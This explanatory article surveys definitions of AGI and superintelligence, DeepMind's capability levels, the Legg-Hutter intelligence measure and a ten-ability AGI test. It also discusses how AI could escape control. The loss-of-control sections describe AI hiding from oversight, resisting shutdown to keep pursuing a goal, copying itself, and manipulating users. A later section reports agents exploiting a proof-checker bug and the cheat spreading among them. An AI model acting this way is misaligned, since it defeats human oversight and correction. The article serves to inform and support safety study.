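# AGI, Superintelligence and the Capabilities AI Would Need to Control Human Lives

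## What AGI, superintelligence and control mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Loss of control is a scenario in which AI comes to operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only through extreme sacrifice or not at all. Researchers disagree about how capable an AI would need to be to cause this. Some think it would take a superintelligence, and others think the system would not even have to be an AGI.

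### Where the terms come from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

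Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in Good's argument, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. In the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that such a loop could in theory produce growth faster than any exponential, but that in finite natural systems friction typically slows such growth well before it runs away.

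The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He used it for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military task, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud worried about a war machine that ran itself, without the tiredness and reluctance that slow human armies.

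Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, had not seen Gubrud's paper. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects in about 2002 with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In the book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin used the term for research that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. Goertzel also helped organise the first AGI workshop, in 2006, and the first full AGI conference, in 2008. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had kept such ambitions quiet to protect their reputations. Legg later co-founded DeepMind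 and is one of Genewein's co-authors.

The new name appealed to researchers partly because they thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, such as beating the world champion at chess, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Her objection applies to the view that general intelligence is a single faculty. It is weaker against most current definitions of AGI, which are based only on how many tasks a system can do and how well.

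The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The full quotation, given in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), shows that he offered this wording tentatively. The paper also includes a definition by the philosopher David Chalmers, who put superintelligence at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse. Bostrom did not specify how large the gap must be. His definition also leaves out goals and power, so his argument that one superintelligence could take control of the world needs further premises.

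Under any of these definitions, a superintelligence is also general. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) uses Good's wording to argue that a machine that outdoes every person in every intellectual domain must have some intelligence in all of them.

### How high "human level" is

The physicist Anthony Aguirre criticizes the phrase "human level" for two reasons in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. People differ so much in their ability at any given kind of mental work that there is no single level to match. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine can be far ahead of people in some while lagging in others, a pattern researchers call a jagged profile.

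Aguirre still uses the term AGI, but his "full" AGI must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help. It must also learn new skills and apply its abilities in new fields. He acknowledges that no human can do this, and asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of, from scientists to chief executives, combined into one tireless worker.

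Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system that did most office work only as well as an average person would count as AGI for them, but Aguirre would call it "human-competitive" general-purpose AI. That is two grades below full AGI on his scale, with "expert-competitive" AI in between. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI models, defines it as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months, which falls between the other two definitions. So two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Definitions of superintelligence differ less, since Aguirre and the DeepMind researchers both place it above what large groups of experts can do together.

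Some of the confusion comes from treating how general a system is and how well it performs as the same thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for everything else. Another system could take on nearly any request but handle most of them badly. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, from September 2026, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas says many people who now talk about AGI mean what he would call ASI.

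### Ability, propensity and opportunity

An AI would need more than advanced capabilities to take control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review commissioned by the UK government, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the loss-of-control scenarios that most concern them. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a tendency to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Someone who argues that an AI "could take over" may have only one of these conditions in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

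To control human lives, an AI would broadly need to be able to hide from oversight, plan and act alone in complicated surroundings, and defeat attempts to regain control. It would have to be an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without instruction at each step.

People might give a system the propensity to resist control by building or instructing it to do so, out of malice or from a belief that humanity ought to hand over to its successors. The more common worry is that a system turns out misaligned, with goals or behaviour that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens in their earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The first is that feedback rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to summarise texts using ratings from people who had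 little time. The summaries became more convincing but less true, and they often contained invented quotations that the raters took for real ones. The second is that a system learns the wrong lesson from sound feedback. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that began in one particular place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went back to the old spot.

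Getting from a misplaced coin to resistance to human control takes a further argument. Most goals are harder to reach reliably under an overseer who might interfere. A machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would therefore have a reason to stop people switching it off, since it could not fetch coffee afterwards. Some mathematical models support the general claim that most of the lessons a sufficiently capable, goal-pursuing system could draw from training would lead it to undermine control or seek power. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also gives reasons for caution. Some key models assume, for simplicity, that every possible lesson is equally likely, which is false. Many also rely on the notion of an AI's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in general-purpose systems. The models are a reason to test for the tendency, but they cannot show how common it would be.

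Opportunity depends on where people deploy the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or financial system, for instance), what the AI has access to, and what it has permission to do, such as run code, make payments or open accounts. An AI with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bases its advice to governments on opportunity, the third condition. Stix and colleagues argue that policymakers can limit access and permissions now, while the role of capability and propensity is still poorly understood.

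The conditions also affect one another. Better safeguards raise the minimum ability an AI would need to undermine control, and generous permissions lower it. A single intelligence score therefore cannot mark when AI becomes able to take control.

### Degrees of control over human lives

"Controlling human lives" covers very different situations, the mildest of which is influence over what people choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Influence like this can change many decisions, but people still make those decisions themselves and can ignore the advice.

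The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. A system that can prevent this has escaped control, but that alone does not give it control over people. Computer viruses, likewise, have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

AI would have much more power over people if it ran the institutions they depend on. METR points out that AI systems automating major corporate, military or governmental functions would have power and resources they could misuse if misaligned. People might still be able to switch such systems off, but doing so would also stop whatever the systems ran, so regaining control could be extremely disruptive.

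The most extreme loss of control is permanent disempowerment, in which people can never recover the ability to decide their own future. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and notes that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction. People might survive in a dystopia or at the margins of a world they no longer control.

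Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. They call small, containable events "deviation", very damaging events that people can still contain "bounded" loss of control, and the most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction, "strict" loss of control. To draw these lines, they plotted twelve scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. This method is reasonable for comparing disasters but works poorly for a world in which people survive without power. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain.

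People could reach the worse degrees by two routes. In active loss of control, the AI undermines human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions over until they cannot take them back. They may do so because the AI's decisions are too fast or complex to check, because they trust it, or because a competitor who delegates more would otherwise get ahead. AI could end up running institutions this way without misbehaving or having any propensity to undermine human control. Researchers have studied the passive route much less, according to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

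Definitions of loss of control differ on how intelligent the AI has to be. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that some writers tie it to AI more intelligent than humans, while others refer explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The glossary of AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, defines "uncontrollable AI" as AI that can defeat any measure people take to correct it or restrict its influence. Such a system need not be an AGI or a superintelligence. If its abilities are uneven enough, one exceptional skill might be sufficient, such as hacking so well that nobody could shut it down or remove it from the internet, or manipulating people with great skill.

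## Google DeepMind's scale from AGI to superintelligence

Researchers at Google DeepMind have published two schemes for ranking AI systems up to superintelligence. The first, from 2023, grades a system by the share of skilled adults it can match. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) sets out the second, which compares superintelligence with groups of experts as large as a whole research field. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, co-wrote both papers.

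### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the older scheme in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI". They examined nine earlier definitions and found that all stressed generality but some ignored performance. Their scheme is a grid of performance and generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

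| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
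| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none (this would be ASI) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, such as people who are literate and fluent in English for English writing. A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI best matched most earlier ideas of AGI.

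The scheme grades what a system can do, regardless of what happens inside it or whether anyone deploys it. Users can get worse results than the grade suggests. The image generator DALL-E 2 counted as Expert because it drew better than most people, but ordinary users might get only Competent results because good prompts were hard to write.

The percentiles are less exact than they look because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or how many of them a system must pass. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on the levels, finds that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel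 objected that the grid has five grades of performance above zero but treats generality as all or nothing. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), divides generality into five levels too.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 0, people work without AI. At levels 1 to 3, AI is first a tool for small sub-tasks, then a consultant that does substantial work when asked, then a collaborator on equal terms. At level 4, "Expert", the AI leads and people guide it, and at level 5, "Agent", it is fully autonomous. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. For example, someone with a self-driving car might still drive it manually to teach a learner.

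In 2023 Google DeepMind's researchers expected full autonomy to come with Exceptional AGI or ASI, and thought the most extreme risks would probably emerge at those levels too. Below Expert AGI, they expected risks to come mainly from what people did with the systems. Developers have already let AI act alone before reaching those top levels. Genewein and colleagues, who still write of human-level AGI as a future milestone, report that AI can autonomously find, confirm and draft patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Such systems may not meet the strict definition of full autonomy (level 5), which includes knowing when to consult a person, but a system can evidently have a lot of freedom to act without being near the top of the capability scale.

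In theory, an "oracle" could also answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of its own. Genewein and colleagues doubt that this would remove the danger. An oracle built only to predict accurately would have an implicit incentive to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Human oversight is also slow and expensive, so companies would be under pressure to turn the oracle into an agent.

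### The Legg-Hutter score

Percentiles cannot distinguish between systems that are already better than everyone. For a scale that continues past that point, Genewein and colleagues turn to a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, who is also one of their co-authors, set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

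Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. One simple example is a game of guessing how many heads will come up when two coins land.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
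- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simple ones more weight because an intelligent reasoner generally prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, produces the same first four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

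Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that scored 0.6 in all three would get 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525. An agent with a perfect 1 in the first and 0 in the others would get 0.5, so the mediocre generalist scores higher. An agent that had mastered only the third would get 0.125. This is why Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, scores very low. Legg and Hutter think that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

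The score does not show which environments an agent has mastered. In the same example, the first two agents score almost the same, at 0.525 and 0.5, but they can do very different things.

AIXI has the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, updates their probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average. Genewein and colleagues call this endpoint "universal AI" and place ASI somewhere below it. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate the score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the score unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

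The score also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure the length of programs. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter treat this as a minor problem, since translating from one machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) recalls his earlier proof that the choice of machine can matter. If a one-bit program produced chess on some machine and every other program needed 100 extra bits, chess would carry almost all the weight, and Deep Blue would score near the top. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, for instance to the machine with the fewest internal states.

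These problems would make the score unusable for grading real models, but Genewein and colleagues say they do not use it literally. They take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum with no natural stopping point at human level, and they define AGI and ASI by comparison with people.

### The bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues' median-human AGI is the same as Competent AGI on the older scale. Their definition of ASI is much more demanding than the older scale's top level, which requires a system to beat every individual. An ASI must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It should also finish faster, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less.

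If the group has 20,000 members, it does 200,000 expert-years of work in ten years, and the ASI has to produce something better in one year. The ASI would also have to do this across virtually all areas of human activity, so a machine that outdid the world's physicists but was poor at law or engineering would not qualify.

The definition limits human experts to the technology of 2010 because a standard based on human performance would otherwise rise as people's tools improved. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task. Experts with only 2010 technology could not do that within ten years.

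Fixing the date solves the logical problem but makes the comparison hypothetical, because nobody can recruit 20,000 experts who have never used anything invented since. It also makes the bar less useful for judging whether an AI could take control, because an AI that could beat the experts of 2010 might still lose to people defending themselves with current technology, including other AI systems. Morris and colleagues had left open whether people in such comparisons should have tools. They suggested that the answer might depend on the task, and that a self-driving car, for example, should compete with a driver who has modern safety aids.

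Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as ASI once adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its performance. This deals with the moving baseline, because the people can use whatever tools they like. They rejected it partly because it could be far harder to meet than the first definition, since people using AI might keep contributing well after the AI had met that one. They also thought readers might conclude that people no longer mattered, when people would still have to use the ASI to produce things they found worthwhile.

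The gap between median human ability and an organisation of 20,000 experts is wide. A system at expert level in most fields, but not above it, falls within this gap. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but do not name it separately. Aguirre's "full" AGI, which matches top experts at essentially everything, also belongs here. The gap matters for control because a system could be better than nearly everyone at the skills needed for a takeover and still fall well short of this definition of ASI.

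### Jagged abilities

A second objection is that real systems do not move up such a scale evenly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how uneven a model is. For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's result and divides by the standard deviation of the human results, a measure of how much people vary. The spread of these scores across tasks is the model's "jaggedness index". A model with the same score on every task has an index of 0, however far above or below the human average it is.

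They worked through an example with two Google models from 2025. On a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above average. On visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. Its jaggedness index was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. These two results were closer together, so its index was lower, at 0.91.

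The example is only meant to demonstrate the method, and its two tasks are far too few to establish a trend. The method caps each score, for instance at 3 standard deviations, to keep extreme results from dominating the rest. The cap makes the method useful for finding weaknesses but poor at showing how far a model's best abilities exceed people's, which matters more for loss of control.

Genewein and colleagues accept that progress may be uneven across tasks. Current AI is already superhuman in many respects, so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks by the time it matches the median human at most tasks. ASI requires superhuman ability at virtually everything, so when a system qualifies depends on its weakest areas. The definition is therefore a poor warning sign, because one exceptional skill might be enough for an AI to escape control.

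### Advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. Their main reason is that an AI is a program, and programs have advantages over brains that grow as computers improve. AI can take in several books in seconds, and more computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. It can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and memorise large parts of the internet. Its operators can move it to better hardware, and they can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, then pause or restart the copies. The copies can share experience directly, whereas a person has to put it into words for someone else to study.

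Biology may also have some advantages. Analog computation like the brain's could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time, while machines that exchange data freely may never need such models.

How much these advantages matter depends on the growth of "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* estimates this growth by multiplying three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about 3 times as much. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to run 10 billion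 copies of an AI for every copy that people can run today.

Small changes to the inputs make a large difference over a decade. Some recent research puts the gain from algorithms at six times a year, which would raise the total to 22.5 times a year. If investment stopped growing, the other two trends would give 4.5 times a year. Even if costs fell by a more cautious factor of four each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work on the scale of OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization", and it would not require AI better than today's.

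Tenfold yearly growth in compute could raise ability at different rates. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, ability rises by one step a year. If ability is proportional to compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues regard both as possible, along with anything in between.

### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to ASI. They could all happen at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

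Developers could keep scaling, with larger models, more data and more computing power. This is the only route with a long record to extrapolate from. The most immediate obstacle is that high-quality human text may run out later this decade. Simulations and AI-generated examples could replace it, although a model trained carelessly on its own output can get worse. Money, energy and chips could also run short, and adding chips helps less when more of their time goes to exchanging data.

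A new kind of algorithm could make scaling less important, but nobody can forecast such a breakthrough, and its value might only become clear after someone had paid to test it at full scale. Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI could do the research, tenfold yearly growth would provide 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost in little more than a year. They acknowledge that the tenfold figure includes some growth from extra spending. Without that spending, growth would be 4.5 times a year, and the same increase would take nearly two years. That is still much faster than training people, but artificial researchers would also have to wait for their experiments to finish.

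Today's models may also face what Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". Under this hypothesis, AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would arrive at general relativity, though this is an intuition, not an experimental result. They also say that a large enough group of AI systems might get past the barrier even if it held individual systems near human level.

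The third route is for many AGIs to work together, as people do in a company or a market. The group could be superintelligent even if no member was. An AI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But coordination takes more effort as a group grows, and a thousand copies of one model may lack the variety of skills that makes human teams more capable than their individual members.

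The last route is recursive self-improvement. AI could write better code for its successors, design better chips, or produce data and tools from which later systems learn. Groups of AI systems could also divide up their work and use the resources this saves to expand. Weak versions of this loop already exist, since AI helps researchers write code. The loop might stall if each improvement took more effort than the last. It would also have to wait for factories to make any better chips that AI designs.

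Any self-improvement loop needs a reliable way to tell better systems from worse ones. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheats. A loop with a flaw like this would select for cheating and record it as progress.

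AI capabilities are even harder to measure beyond human level. No laboratory can have 20,000 experts work for ten years each time it tests a model, so people could build an ASI and fail to recognise it, especially if they gave it only mundane tasks.

Governments could deliberately slow progress on any of the four routes, perhaps after a serious accident, but military and economic rivalry would push them to speed it up. Genewein and colleagues treat the strength of each of these obstacles as an open question, so their account is better read as a set of possibilities than as a prediction that ASI will arrive.

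### The limits of superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues point out that an ASI would still have limits. It could not send signals faster than light or compute without energy, and it would often have to act on incomplete information. Building anything physical would take time, and so would experiments on living things or whole economies when no simulation is accurate enough to replace them. Some problems are also logically impossible for any program to solve, such as determining whether an arbitrary piece of code will ever stop running.

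Few of these limits rule out any specific achievement. They do not settle whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate, because a good approximation is often enough when a perfect answer is out of reach. For example, provably perfect chess would require a search too large for even very advanced computers, but chess programs beat every human player without it.

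## A test of AGI built from ten human abilities

Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI did not specify which tasks a system has to pass. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *A Definition of AGI* by listing the tasks. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility is the breadth of a system's abilities, and proficiency is how good it is at each. Their test scores systems from 0% to 100%, and only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

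The definition is based on mental abilities, not economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, have reportedly considered treating a system as AGI once it can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology like the iPhone can also generate billions.

### The theory behind the test

People are the only known example of general intelligence, so the test starts from how psychologists measure it in people. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of more than a century of mental testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but scores on some tests are much more closely correlated than scores on others. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find clusters of closely correlated tests, and they treat each cluster as a sign of an underlying ability.

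*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) explains that the theory arranges abilities in three layers. General intelligence, or "g", is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed, and below those are dozens of narrow ones. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose CHC theory because they consider it the model of human intelligence with the most evidence behind it. It also comes with tests that measure abilities separately, whereas on a more general task a system might use a strength in one area to get around a weakness in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that the theory also fixes the list of abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a system turns out to lack.

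### The ten abilities and their scores

Each ability is worth 10% of the total. The table gives examples of the tasks and the scores from October 2025.

| Ability | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; pass school exams in science and history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | write an essay; find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
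| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | find the rule behind a pattern; work out what another person knows | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | reverse a list; answer questions about a film just after watching it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
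| Visual processing | say what is missing from a picture; rotate a shape mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech in a noisy room; judge which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | copy text; react to a signal; draw circles with a virtual mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The test is a list of tasks that anyone can set and grade by hand, using the best materials available at the time. Some tasks have exact pass marks. A system gets the points for avoiding invented facts if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of SimpleQA questions without searching the internet. For pattern-finding, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of shapes. A system gets no points below the 50th percentile of human scores, half the points from the 50th and full points from the 90th. For speed,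 it has to match the average well-educated adult, and time spent "thinking" counts against it.

Other tasks rely on the grader's judgement, so two people could give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to decide whether a grader has been reasonable.

The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area in the test, so many people with university degrees would fall short. Genewein and colleagues use a lower standard for AGI, the median human.

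In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. Newer models have probably closed some of the gaps. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this skill to ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. These scores cannot be converted into points on the ten-ability test, and they do not show whether Astra can remember anything a week later.

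### The missing memory

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, although training had given them a great deal of knowledge. Training did this by setting their internal parameters. Talking to a user did not change those parameters, so the models learned nothing lasting from the conversation.

To test for this, the grader gives the system something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a set of faces with names or an invented cipher. The grader then asks about it in a fresh session, after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences. Some tasks resemble ordinary office life, such as when a user asks the system to sign formal emails one way and emails to a partner another way, then checks a week later whether it still does so without a reminder.

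A system that earned no marks for long-term memory but full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90%. As an office assistant, it would start each day with no memory of its colleagues, its unfinished projects or the mistakes someone had corrected the day before, so it might be unable to keep the job. A system that earned nine-tenths of the marks for every ability would also score 90% but wouldn't have this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example to warn that the total can be misleading, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

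Developers can partly hide this gap by giving a model very long inputs, such as a record of earlier work or all the code for a program, with each request. The model then uses its working memory in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions". Long inputs are expensive and can overload the model's attention, and the paper argues that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Internet search is another contortion, because a model that looks up facts has less need to recall them accurately. But search mostly retrieves facts from a database, and that can't replace a memory of the model's own experiences. A more lasting solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters while the model works.

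Whether an AI relies on these workarounds matters less to someone who wants to know what it can do in practice. People also use notebooks and search engines, and we don't usually consider them less intelligent for it. An AI that kept good notes could pursue a plan for weeks while scoring zero for memory storage. The test is designed to measure the model's own abilities, so it may understate what the model can do with tools, including what it could do against people.

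### Disputes over the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but concede that other weights could be reasonable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that some failures are much worse than others, since a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience, while a slow one can still learn and reason. He suggests giving more weight to abilities closely tied to general intelligence in people, or that other abilities depend on.

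Reynolds's own example shows how hard this is. It gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, and 6% to speed, but it cuts memory storage to 7%. The system with no long-term memory would then score 93%, higher than it does with equal weights. GPT-5 would rise from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds calls these weights illustrative and wants developers to report the equal-weight score as well.

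*A Definition of AGI* also gives a reason to distrust weights taken from human data. People who do well on reasoning tests usually do well on other mental tests, but this need not be true of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they do not know which abilities matter most in a machine.

Fourati keeps the equal weights but objects to the plain average, because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. He uses a family of averages instead:

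M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

- s₁ to sₙ are the scores for each ability.
- n is the number of abilities, here ten.
- p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise uneven scores more.

For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 at p = 1 and 18 at p = −1. At p = 0 the formula does not work, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, here the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30. His final score is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (He started from an earlier figure of 58% for GPT-5.)

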